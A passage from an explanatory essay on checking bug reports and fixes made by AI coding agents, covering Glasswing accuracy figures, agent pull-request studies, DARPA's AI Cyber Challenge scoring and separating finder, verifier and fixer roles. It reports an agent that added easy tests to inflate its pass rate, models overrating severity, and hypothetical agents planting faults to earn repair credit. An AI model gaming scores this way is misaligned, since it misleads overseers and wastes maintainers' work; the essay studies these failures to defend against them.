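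The selection of the 198 reports is a bigger weakness than their number. Anthropic first sent the contractors the findings that looked most severe, so these reports may not resemble the rest. Anthropic also paid the contractors, and if they saw the model's severity ratings before choosing their own, those ratings could have influenced them. The 89 percent figure measures agreement about severity, not the share of findings that were real.

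Later reviews are better evidence. By 22 May, outside security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical.

| Result of the review | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not confirmed as real | 165 | 9.4% |

Less than a tenth of the findings were false, so the critics who suspected that most of the flaws were imaginary were wrong. But the model overrated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws, so these reviewers saw three times as many exaggerated problems as invented ones.

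Maintainers disagreed with the model even more. About five months after the project began, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, compared the ratings in Anthropic's public record of its findings. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may also prefer not to publish alarming advisories about it. The comparison covers only the minority of findings that maintainers had rated by then.

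Garrity also doubted that over 90 percent of the findings were real, because the record contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. This argument is weaker, because an entry also counts as withdrawn if someone creates a new entry by editing its details, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The low number of fixes may also mean that maintainers are busy. Some told Anthropic that they needed more time and asked it to slow down.

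By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent as valid, according to Anthropic (2026). "Valid" here includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code normally can't run. Under a similarly broad definition, 41 of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings for curl (91 percent) would count as valid because they described a real problem of some sort, but the rate under curl's own definition was 11 percent. A buyer who is told that a scanner is 90 percent accurate therefore needs to know which kinds of findings were counted as correct.

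By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 findings, 3,225 of them without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. That month the company lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated others it had reported. Running many copies of a model can therefore inflate a count even if every copy reports a real flaw.

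The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since criminals could exploit an unpatched flaw. It publishes a digital fingerprint of many findings, which lets anyone check later that the company hasn't changed them. But a fingerprint can't show that a flaw is real or serious, so outsiders still have to wait to judge most of the candidate flaws.

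### An agent that chose easier tests

Coding agents often have more freedom than scanners, which search code that somebody else chose, and an agent can use that freedom to raise its score. In *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, a developer describes how Claude raised the pass rate of its C compiler by adding easy tests while seven hard ones still failed.

The agent could raise its score by adding easy tests, even if the compiler didn't improve. With seven failures, a suite of 100 tests scores 93 percent, a suite of 348 scores 98 percent and a suite of 700 scores 99 percent. The added tests were valid, since they checked things that a C compiler should do, but the agent had picked problems it could already solve. Each of the seven failures stood for a missing feature or a bug that might take a day to find. Counting an easy test the same as one of these overstates the easy test's importance,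 even though nobody described it as serious.

The developer had considered forbidding changes to the tests once they were in place. Another AI model, Google's Gemini, advised against it because some early tests would probably be based on misreadings of the C standard and need correcting. That was reasonable, but it also left Claude free to add convenient tests. After the developer objected, Claude stopped adding tests until it had dealt with the ones it had skipped. It fixed the bugs behind them, and the finished compiler could build the game Doom.

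This anecdote covers one run, with no second run under a different score for comparison. It shows that a coding agent in ordinary use can behave this way, but not how often agents do. The 2025 and 2026 measurements of reward hacking described earlier don't show how often either. METR's tests and *ImpossibleBench* give the agent a fixed task and look for interference with the grading, so they don't measure what an agent does when it can choose its own tasks.

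### Reports and changes that agents submit

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. Two AI models labelled the reports, and people settled cases where the models disagreed. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since reporters don't always say they used AI.

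Among these reports, the valid share of those on which maintainers reached a verdict rose by about 5 percentage points per quarter. Reports were more likely to be valid if AI had helped reproduce the bug, but not if it had helped with the writing. The demonstrations still needed checking, because maintainers rejected 23.5 percent of the AI-generated ones, compared with 5.1 percent of the others.

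Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of their own about bugs that AI had found, after checking each claim. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected 2 and had not decided on the remaining 14. The acceptance rate is 70 percent if the undecided reports are counted and 95 percent if they are not. Across the whole study, maintainers did less work on reports of AI-discovered bugs than on comparable reports, so a low acceptance rate can partly reflect a lack of attention.

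Coding agents more often submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the code or close. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Maintainers merged 71 percent overall, with rates of 84 percent for documentation changes, 64 percent for bug fixes and 55 percent for attempts to make code faster. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers of a different set of projects accepted 83.8 percent of agents' pull requests and 91.0 percent of people's.

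Ehsani and colleagues then read a sample of rejected pull requests and could classify 562 of them. In 228 cases, no person had meaningfully reviewed the change. Another 142 duplicated work in a different pull request, 99 failed the project's automatic checks, and 24 added something the maintainers did not want. The duplicates and unwanted features come closest to needless work, but most of them may not involve invented problems, since two agents can try to fix the same real bug and a person may have asked for the feature.

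The rejection of an agent's pull request is weak evidence about whether the problem was real. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear agent failure in only 35.7 percent. Another 31.2 percent were rejected for workflow reasons, such as inactivity or a newer version of the same change, and the rest had no visible reason.

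Acceptance is also poor evidence that a repair was needed. Of 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79 percent had no visible correction or request for changes. An unnecessary repair that breaks nothing, such as the redundant check for empty baskets in the online shop, could easily be accepted.

Claims about speed are easier to test, because anyone can run the old and new code and time them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,262 performance problems that agents set out to fix. The researchers re-ran 23 of the fixes that maintainers had rejected, and only 6 delivered what the agent had claimed. This was a small pilot, and rejected fixes are likely to be worse than merged ones. Maintainers' decisions were more closely tied to the agent's record in the same project than to anything the researchers could identify in the fix itself. Acceptance rose from 31–37 percent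 to 70 percent as an agent built up a good record. A trusted agent could therefore probably get a worthless fix accepted more easily than a newcomer.

None of these studies measures how often agents change code that needs no change, because maintainers rarely record whether a merged repair was necessary. A controlled test gives some idea. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports about problems somebody had already fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but five recent models made undesirable changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation.

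Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first helped, but it caused a different mistake. When an earlier fix had solved only part of the problem, agents wrongly concluded that nothing remained to be done. Each report came from someone else and had once been true, so the agents had not invented these problems. They had failed to verify that the bugs still existed before going ahead with fixes. If every closed issue earned a point, they would have earned points for unnecessary work.

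### Why a break-and-fix loop could go unnoticed

None of these studies describes an agent in everyday use that broke something and later got credit for fixing it. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because none of them was designed to find it. They evaluate each report or pull request separately, but an induced problem involves at least two events, which may be days apart. In the online shop, Monday's change to the delivery rule and Wednesday's repair would count as two merged pull requests, and both would raise the agent's success rate.

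Records from inside companies have a similar gap. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents at Meta and found misbehaviour in about 30 percent of runs. Its three main categories are departures from the user's instructions, faulty reasoning and failed attempts to use tools. An agent that breaks a rule on Monday might appear under one of these headings, but if it repairs the damage on Wednesday, that run would look like good work. To connect the two runs, someone would have to trace the repaired line back to the change that broke it and find out who or what made that change.

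The second step can be difficult. Many agents commit under the account of the person who runs them, so the history may show only a developer's name. Projects often combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can hide the commit that caused the fault. Maintainers seldom trace where ordinary bugs came from. The curl team works out when each confirmed vulnerability entered the code, but 36 of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings were not vulnerabilities.

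Even a complete history would contain many cases where an agent repaired a fault it had introduced by accident. Suppose an agent wrote 60 percent of the shop's changes last year and has since repaired 50 faults introduced by the shop's changes that year. If its work is as reliable as everyone else's, about 30 of those faults will be its own. Chance alone could easily make that number 27 or 33, so three planted faults would not stand out. The agent may also have no memory of its earlier session, so it could cause a fault by mistake and later report it in good faith.

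Some companies now build systems that are bound to cause some of the bugs they later fix. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes one that works through a product's specification, tries each thing a user might do, records whatever breaks and repairs it. This is a sensible way to find faults that no one has reported, but when a repair damages something else, a later round can find the damage and count it as another discovery. The log will then show a system that keeps finding and fixing bugs, even though it caused some of them.

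## Requiring proof that a problem is real and was there before

Checking for a manufactured problem before rewarding the agent is easier than searching the records afterwards. A *reproduction requirement* means a report counts only if someone else can follow it and see the fault. It works best with a *baseline state*, a copy of the system saved before the agent could change it. If the same fault appears in that copy, the agent did not plant it.

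### Six steps and one small bug

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Before the agent can change anything, the owner saves the code, its settings, some sample data and the outside software it depends on, in a place the agent can't write to.
2. The reporter supplies a test, and the owner runs it on the saved copy. It should fail in the way the report describes.
3. The owner repeats the run to exclude a random failure.
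4. The owner applies the proposed fix and nothing else. The test should now pass.
5. The owner runs all the other tests, and those that passed before should still pass.
6. Someone compares the result that the test treats as correct with a specification that the reporter did not write, such as a manual or a contract.

Suppose an agent reports that the online shop miscalculates vouchers. A customer who uses a 10-euro voucher on an 8-euro basket gets a total of −2 euros. The agent's test builds this basket and checks that the total is 0. On the saved copy, the total is −2 in all 20 runs. The agent's first patch sets the total to 0 whenever a customer uses a voucher, and its second patch changes only negative totals.

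| Basket and voucher | Correct total | Saved copy | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 euros, 10-euro voucher | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 euros, 10-euro voucher | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 euros, no voucher | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first patch passes the reporter's test but fails step 5, because it makes a 20-euro basket free. The second passes both. The owner then reads in the shop's terms that a voucher can reduce a bill to zero but the shop doesn't refund any unused value. The fault is therefore real, it existed before the agent had access, and the second patch fixes it.

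Step 2 is easy to skip. In Farrag's replication, a coding agent usually ran only its own corrected program, which could not show that the original was broken.

Step 3 matters because some tests fail at random. If a test fails in 10 percent of runs whatever the code does, it has a 9 percent chance of failing once before the fix and passing once after it. Requiring five failures in a row reduces the chance of a false confirmation to less than 1 in 100,000, but it would reject almost every real fault that appears in only 10 percent of runs. For such faults, it is better to compare 100 runs before the fix with 100 runs after it. If the fault were still there, all 100 later runs would pass only about 3 times in 100,000. Some self-play systems use a weaker version of this check by running each generated program twice.

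### How each form fares

Running the test stops most invented problems. The agent that reported a crash with an empty basket can't write a test that crashes the checkout by sending an empty basket through it, because the shop rejects the basket first. But it can write a test that skips this check by calling the payment function directly. The function then crashes, although no customer could make that happen. The owner can prevent this by requiring tests to use the same pages that customers use. Similarly, under curl's disclosure policy, a fault generally isn't a vulnerability if it appears only when an application uses curl's functions in an undocumented way.

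To detect induced problems, the owner runs the test on both the saved copy and the current code.

| Saved copy | Current code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The fault predates the agent's access |
| Passes | Fails | A later change caused or exposed the fault |
| Fails | Passes | Someone has already fixed it |
| Passes | Passes | The test shows no fault |

The delivery charge that the agent broke on Monday belongs in the second row. The owners should still fix it, but they have good reason not to reward anyone for finding it until they know which change broke it.

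The reason for the failure matters too. Suppose the agent adds gift cards to the shop after the owners saved their copy, and plants a fault in how the shop calculates a card's balance. A test of the balance fails on the saved copy as well, but only because that copy has no gift cards. An owner who saw only that the test failed on both copies would wrongly conclude that the fault was old.

curl's policy also works as a rough baseline rule, because it covers only flaws in released versions. If someone commits a flaw on Monday and reports it on Wednesday, with no release in between, it does not count as a vulnerability. The rule has an awkward side effect. Someone who wanted credit for a planted flaw would have to leave it in place until a release delivered it to users.

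An inflated problem can pass all six steps. The misspelling in the shop's message is there, it predates the agent, the patch corrects it, and a dictionary confirms the spelling, but none of this makes it serious. In curl, a crash caused by a malicious server usually does not count as a security problem if the server can do nothing worse, because it can cause as much trouble by stalling. Experts also change their minds about the same evidence. In *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that he had confirmed a vulnerability on Friday afternoon and then decided that it was "just a bug".

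Step 6 matters most when the test itself is wrong. Suppose the shop correctly gives free delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros, and an agent reports this as a fault. Its test checks that such an order is charged for delivery, and it fails on the saved copy every time. The agent changes "at least 50" to "more than 50". The test now passes, and so do all the others, because none of them covers an order of exactly 50 euros. The change passes the first five steps even though it introduces the same bug that the agent planted on Monday in the earlier example. Only the shop's published delivery terms show that the old behaviour was right.

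In a real report, OSS-Scanner recommended one such change to curl. A test would also have reproduced the three false positives from the Mythos scan, and only curl's documentation showed that they were not faults. But a specification can be unclear or fail to cover a case, and curl's policy allows for arguments about what the documentation means. If the agent can edit the documentation, the owner needs a saved copy of that as well.

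### Proof in the AI Cyber Challenge

The largest trial of such rules was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, programs built by seven teams searched for flaws in real open-source projects and repaired them without human help. The final lasted about 143 hours, and the organisers had added 63 flaws for the programs to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*.

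Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a team could earn up to 2 points for proving a flaw and up to 6 for patching one, and both values fell by as much as half as time ran out. To prove a flaw, a team had to submit an input that reliably crashed the software when the organisers ran it through a fixed entry program. The crash had to show a flaw in the project's own code, so a flaw in the entry program alone earned nothing.

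The organisers tested each patch by itself on the original code. The patched code had to build, pass the functional tests and not crash on any of the inputs that the teams or the organisers had found for that flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), written by one of the competing teams, explains that this encourages teams to fix the underlying fault rather than block one input. In the voucher example, a patch that handled only the combination of 8 and 10 euros would fail once another reporter tried 7 and 10.

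These rules also kept anyone from earning points by repairing damage that a patch had caused, because patches never went into the code that the teams were searching. An owner whose agent works on a live system can't keep patches out completely, because useful ones eventually have to go into the code.

Wrong submissions reduced a team's score. For each challenge, the organisers multiplied the points by

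1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team with 90 percent accuracy kept nearly all its points, a team with 50 percent kept 94 percent, and a team with 25 percent kept 68 percent. An occasional wrong guess therefore cost almost nothing, but a flood of them was expensive. Duplicate patches counted as inaccurate, while patches that failed the functional tests did not count either way, because developers normally revise their work after a failed test.

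The security company Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty. Only 61.8 percent of its proofs and 31.7 percent of its patches were accurate, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges. Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, but would have come second without the penalties. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), second place earned 3 million dollars and third place 1.5 million.

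Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Most teams' proofs were more than 80 percent accurate, and a machine could reject the failed ones before a maintainer looked at them. There was no comparison group without a proof requirement, so these figures can't show how many false reports the requirement prevented.

Proofs are also a poor way to count flaws. One team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single planted flaw. The organisers rewarded only one proof per flaw, but an owner who rewarded every valid proof would have rewarded that flaw more than 1,200 times. Grouping similar crashes reduces this risk, but it can also merge separate flaws. Some systems treated five flaws in a program called shadowsocks, which differed only in their line numbers, as one.

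### Patches that pass every check

Zhang and colleagues also tested how far automatic checks can be trusted to confirm a repair. They gave two coding agents, both using AI models from 2025, a working proof of each of the 63 flaws and asked for patches. The patches then went through the build, the proof and the functional tests, and two experts read those that passed.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Of these, wrong according to the experts |
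|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) |

Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for instance, an agent might just cap the number of repetitions. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Others introduced new bugs, such as a memory leak. Zhang and colleagues put the share of wrong patches at 16 and 21 percent for the two highest-scoring teams in the final. Newer models may well do better, but the experiment shows how much a test suite can miss.

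Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's competition, therefore calls a patch that stops the proof from working only "likely correct". Its example is a patch that wraps a Java program in code that catches every error, which prevents the crash but leaves the fault in place. DARPA's rules banned such patches, including one that fixes a memory error by never releasing any memory. Enforcing the ban requires a reviewer who understands the code.

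A sham repair can also let the agent earn a second reward for the same flaw. If the owners reward each closed issue and the first patch blocks only one input, the agent can later report another input that triggers the same fault. Testing that input on the saved copy will show that the fault is old, so the second report will also earn a reward. The owners can avoid this by rerunning earlier proofs with small variations and checking whether a single better patch would have stopped both inputs.

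### What bounty programmes and automatic checks require

Bounty programmes have moved towards the second step of the procedure. In May 2026 GitHub asked researchers to prepare a working demonstration before submitting a report. In July, GitHub (2026) still described "an increasing queue", and mentioned both new researchers and faster work by existing ones. The rule did not reduce the workload enough, but the longer queue may contain fewer false reports, so it is not evidence that the rule failed.

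Google cut its standard rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser and, as SecurityWeek reports, asked for "concrete proof that a bug exists". It now prefers short reports that contain little more than a way to trigger the flaw. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) adds that Google gives extra consideration to reports that suggest a fix. In its open-source programme, Google demanded stronger proof only "for certain tiers", as quoted by CSO Online, and this did not stop the large number of invalid reports.

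None of these programmes seems to have published false-report rates from before and after it began requiring proof. The closest measurement comes from Jin and Chen's filter, which ran both the original program and the proposed fix. It removed most of the wrong rejections on one set of tasks, but far fewer in Farrag's replication.

Even if people send just as many false reports, a proof rule can make them cheaper to reject. In the earlier example, a company received 1,000 speculative reports, 20 of them real, and paid 30 dollars to check each one. Suppose a machine can run each report's test for 50 cents, and all 20 real reports and 50 false ones pass. The company then pays 500 dollars for the machine and 2,100 for people to check the remaining 70, or 2,600 dollars instead of 30,000. But if a person has to read each report to find out whether it contains a proof, most of the cost remains.

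Many projects already run such checks on proposed changes. At curl, about 200 automated jobs build and test a change on different systems. They cover the fifth step well, but they don't show that there was anything to fix.

Random failures weaken these checks too. curl's guide for contributors warns that an unreliable test may fail in any job, and it lists several recurring problems of this kind in the Windows jobs. If each of 200 jobs failed at random once in 200 runs, a harmless change would still have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. Developers then get used to dismissing failures, and an agent that reruns a job until it passes can hide a real but intermittent fault.

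Fixes prepared in private may miss some automatic checks. According to *curl security moves again*, automatic jobs don't run in the private copies of a project that GitHub provides for security work. curl prepares fixes for its most serious flaws in private and merges them at most 48 hours before a release, so the public checks have little time to find a mistake.

### Objections to demanding proof

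A strict proof requirement rejects some real faults because they don't appear on every run. An owner needs about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1 percent of them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran each proof only once and discarded valid ones.

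A missing proof is also weak evidence that a report is false. The organisers sent the teams 13 reports without proofs, 5 of them wrong, and asked the teams to judge each one. The Trail of Bits system answered only when it had a matching proof, so it judged just one report, correctly. Another team's system relied mainly on a language model's judgement and got 10 of the 13 right.

Owners can deal with this by reading unproven reports separately and not paying for them automatically. The competition's organisers changed the scoring instead. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw before its patch could score, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers accepted patches without a proof and tested them against other teams' proofs, which works only if somebody eventually finds one. Three teams repaired flaws in shadowsocks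 that they had not proved, because the same mistake occurred in five places.

Honest reporters also have to spend time on proof, although much less than they used to. Stenberg writes that producing a demonstration was once a really complicated part of a reporter's work and is now "just a prompt or two". If someone who can't program notices a wrong delivery charge, the owner can have an agent write the test from that person's description, as long as someone checks the test against the delivery terms.

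The same tools make misleading proofs easy to produce. Some are easy to expose. Trying to run the attack would have shown that the debugger output curl received in 2025 was fake. (An owner should run a stranger's program only on an isolated machine.) A working demonstration of something harmless is harder to deal with, because it passes the automatic steps and a person must then judge whether it matters. In *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, Stenberg noted seven new reports, one of which was eventually confirmed. Report quality remained high, but many of the recent reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. When proofs are easy to produce, maintainers therefore have fewer imaginary faults to investigate but more decisions to make about severity.

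The baseline state also becomes less useful as agents write more of the code. Suppose the shop's owners saved a copy in January, and by December agents have replaced 80 percent of the code. The January copy can't show whether a fault in the new code was planted. If the owners saved a new copy every month, a fault planted in March would be in the April copy and so look like an old one. They would need to keep every copy and find the earliest one that contains the fault.

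### What version history can establish

A repository's history makes this search quick. If a test passes on an old version and fails on the current one, 1,000 commits later, the owner runs the test on the middle version and keeps whichever half contains the change from pass to fail. About ten such steps find the first commit where the test fails. For the delivery charge, that is Monday's commit. The test has to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half.

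The commit that makes a test fail may not contain the faulty line. DARPA's scoring guide gives the example of a settings change that switches on old, vulnerable code nobody could reach before. Similarly, if an agent switches on a gift-card page that a person wrote badly years ago, a search for the commit that made the test fail leads to the agent's commit. The agent exposed customers to the fault but didn't write it, so the owners have to decide whether that counts as causing the problem.

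Two changes that are harmless separately can cause a fault together. Suppose an agent changes a shop's software to store prices in cents, and the next day a person adds a discount that subtracts 5, meaning 5 euros, so the customer gets only 5 cents off. A search for the commit that introduced the fault leads to the person's commit, although the discount would have worked before the agent's change. A fault can also appear without any commit, for example when an outside service changes its behaviour.

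Looking up who last edited the faulty line is even less reliable. Stenberg calculates that people have written and rewritten the average line of curl's code 4.14 times. The last person to edit a line may only have tidied it, and someone else may have introduced the mistake several versions earlier.

The names and dates in the history also need protection. In Git, which most projects use to record versions, whoever makes a commit can set its author and date, and someone with enough permissions can rewrite earlier commits. Owners who rely on the history should keep a copy that agents can't change, give each agent its own account, and record which session made each commit.

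With those precautions, version history is better evidence that an agent didn't cause a fault than that it caused one deliberately. If a test fails in the same way on a version from before the agent's first access, the agent did not write the fault. When the search leads to the agent's own commit, the owner knows which change to examine but not whether the fault was deliberate.

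## Separating roles and changing what is paid

Owners who can't tell whether an agent planted a fault deliberately can still arrange the work so that planting one earns no reward. They can divide the work among agents with different permissions, or change what the reward depends on. They can also test the arrangement by planting faults of their own.

### Three agents instead of one

In the online shop, one agent opened issues, judged how serious they were, wrote the patches and collected the points. Suppose the owners replace it with three agents.

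| Role | What it can do | What it doesn't see | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Read and run a copy of the code | Which faults the owners planted as a test | Each confirmed fault, at the severity the verifier sets |
| Verifier | Run tests on saved copies and read the shop's terms | Who sent the report, and how serious they called it | Correct verdicts on reports whose answer the owners already know |
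| Fixer | Propose changes to the code | Who will get the next repair | Each repair that passes the checks |

The finder can't edit the delivery rule, so it can't break the rule and then report the fault. It also earns nothing from repairs, so it has no reason to recommend a large repair when a small one would do. It still gains by reporting doubtful faults and calling them serious, which is why someone else has to judge its reports.

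The verifier's reward must not depend on its verdict. If it were rewarded for each report it accepted, it would gain by accepting false ones, and a reward for each rejection would encourage it to dismiss real faults.

The fixer is harder to control because it must be able to change the code. It can plant a fault, wait for the finder to report it, and hope to get the repair. In the earlier example, a repair earned 100 dollars and cost 20, planting the fault cost 5, and the average fine was 20, so the agent gained an average of 55 dollars per fault. If the owners choose among four fixers at random, the one that planted the fault gets the repair one time in four, so its average margin on the repair falls from 80 dollars to 20. It still pays 25 dollars in planting costs and fines, so it loses 5 dollars on average. With only three fixers, it would gain about 2 dollars.

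This works only if the four fixers earn separately. If they are copies of one model, and its developer trains it on their combined reward, each planted fault still earns the group 55 dollars whichever copy repairs it, even if the copies have separate accounts and permissions.

### Doctors who sell medicine

The best evidence on separation comes from medicine. A doctor who both prescribes and sells drugs profits from their own diagnoses, like the mechanic in the credence goods model. Taiwan began separating the two roles in two cities in March 1997, and South Korea separated them nationwide in 2000.

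After protests from doctors, Taiwan let clinics continue to dispense medicines if they employed a pharmacist on site. The policy was introduced gradually, and *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership* (Chen, Gertler and Yang, 2013) compares clinics before and after it reached them. At clinics without a pharmacy, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 2.1 percentage points, and the average cost of the drugs prescribed fell by 4.9 percent. Together, these changes reduced drug spending by 7.1 percent.

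The rule did not apply to young children or the elderly, and spending on their drugs hardly changed. This makes it less likely that something else caused the fall. However, doctors could still profit from diagnostic tests, and they ordered slightly more of them. Total spending on these clinics' patients fell by only 1.8 percent.

Of the clinics without a pharmacy at the start, 38 percent avoided the rule by adding one, and the policy had no effect on how much their doctors prescribed. A pharmacist's salary is a fixed cost, so adding a pharmacy made the most sense for busy clinics. The clinics that added one had 68 percent more visits than those that didn't.

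Other clinics set up a nominally separate pharmacy next door. *Adverse pharmaceutical payment incentives and providers' behaviour* (2007) found that such "gateway pharmacies" filled 79 percent of prescriptions after a change in payment rules in 2002. The study identified them mainly by how many of their prescriptions came from a single clinic, so the figure is more direct evidence of close ties than of common ownership.

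South Korea's rule was stricter. The US health research agency AHRQ summarises the rule's effects in *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, which covers 50,999 episodes of illness at 1,372 clinics.

| Illness | Patients given antibiotics before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 80.8% | 72.8% |
| Bacterial | 91.6% | 89.7% |

Antibiotics do not work against viruses, so the drop was largest where the treatment was least useful, as one would expect if profit had caused some of the prescribing. But nearly three quarters of patients with viral illnesses still received antibiotics from doctors who no longer earned anything by selling them. Habit, caution or patients' expectations may explain much of this remaining prescribing.

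A larger decline followed later measures. According to *Antibiotic control policies in South Korea, 2000-2013*, the share of patients with acute nose and throat infections who received antibiotics fell from 72.9 percent in 2002 to 42.7 percent in 2013. During that time, the government also reviewed prescriptions and published results. Separation was already in force in 2002, so it can't explain the whole decline. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much each measure contributed.

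Areas of South Korea with few doctors or pharmacies are exempt from separation. Yuk, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Consumption of pharmaceutical drugs in exception region*, found that painkillers and steroids made up a larger share of pharmacies' drug purchases there, but found no clear difference for antibiotics. This is weak evidence, because the exempt areas are mostly rural and their patients may need different drugs.

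The reform was also expensive. Strikes forced the government to change parts of it and raise medical fees substantially, according to Kwon (2003) in *Pharmaceutical reform and physician strikes in Korea*. *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics* reports that fees rose by as much as 44 percent and that drugs had brought in more than 40 percent of many clinics' revenue.

These reforms tested whether separating roles reduces unnecessary treatment, which is close to an inflated problem. They provide little evidence about induced problems, since few doctors make their patients ill to sell them drugs. But the ways around the rule have equivalents in software. A company that sells a bug finder and a bug fixer as two products still has an interest in reporting more faults, just as a clinic with a pharmacy next door has an interest in prescribing more drugs.

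### An AI model as the verifier

An owner could also use an AI model to check reports. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent. The reports came from a static analyser, a conventional program that looks for faults by reading code without running it. Developers had already examined 433 of its alarms by hand and found 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs.

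Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged the same alarms, with different amounts of help. The ranges in the table run from the best to the worst of the four.

| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs dismissed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A basic prompt | 26–52% | 16–38% |
| A prompt with example verdicts | 43–72% | 17–41% |
| LLM4SA, which adds a lot of surrounding code | 84–96% | 14–35% |
| LLM4PFA, which checks whether the fault can be reached | 94–98% | 12–25% |

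With the basic prompt, the models judged 40 to 55 percent of the alarms correctly. A verifier that dismissed every alarm, as one older system in the study did, would have been right 76 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a verifier when most alarms are false.

LLM4PFA did better because it broke the question into parts. Conventional analysis collects the conditions under which the program would reach the suspect line, and the model then checks whether they can all be true at once. Suppose an alarm warns that the online shop divides by zero when it calculates the average price in an empty basket. If the program rejects empty baskets before it reaches that line, the conditions contradict each other and the alarm is false.

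With Claude Opus 4 as the model, this method would leave developers with about 112 alarms to read instead of 433. Tencent's developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, so this would save 53 to 107 hours. The model would cost about 52 dollars, but it would dismiss 13 real bugs. That may be acceptable if the bugs are minor, but not if any of them could expose customers' payments.

The static analyser earned no reward and did not change its reports to suit the verifier. A finder trained to get reports accepted might learn which descriptions the verifier tends to believe. The Tencent results therefore show that a model can filter out the analyser's mistakes, but not how well it would filter reports from a finder that benefits from misleading it.

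### When the verifier shares the finder's mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts 10 percent of false reports. If a second verifier has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently, only 1 percent of false reports get past both. If the second verifier instead repeats 80 percent of the first one's mistakes, 8 percent get past both, and the second check is hardly worth paying for.

Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes because they learned from the same data. If the model has learned a wrong rule about Verilog, a second copy will probably apply it too. In Mahmud's tests, five answers from one model nearly always agreed. A finder built from the same model as the verifier can also draft ten versions of a report and submit the one it would itself accept.

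Training two models together can make this worse. Suppose one model writes the shop's delivery rule, another writes the tests, and both are rewarded when the tests pass. The code wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros, and the test expects that charge. Both models get the full reward, so training reinforces the mistake even if they never communicate or plan anything. Pu and colleagues saw a simpler version when they rewarded a solver for giving consistent answers, and its answers became consistent but wrong.

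Using a different model as the verifier helps only where it makes different mistakes from the finder. Giving the verifier evidence that the finder did not produce, such as the result of running the program or the shop's published terms, is more reliable. The owner can also withhold the finder's explanation until the verifier has reached a first verdict, so that persuasive writing has less influence on the verifier. When the two models are trained together, part of the reward has to come from tests or answers that neither model wrote.

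### The cost of diagnosing a fault twice

Separating the roles adds cost because several agents have to understand the same fault. Suppose one agent can understand a fault for 30 dollars and fix it for another 20. With separate roles, the fixer might spend 15 dollars working out what the finder already knew, and the verifier might spend 10 on its check, so each fault would cost 75 dollars instead of 50. Over 100 faults, that adds 2,500 dollars. If a needless repair costs 100 dollars, separation has to prevent 25 needless repairs to cover the added cost.

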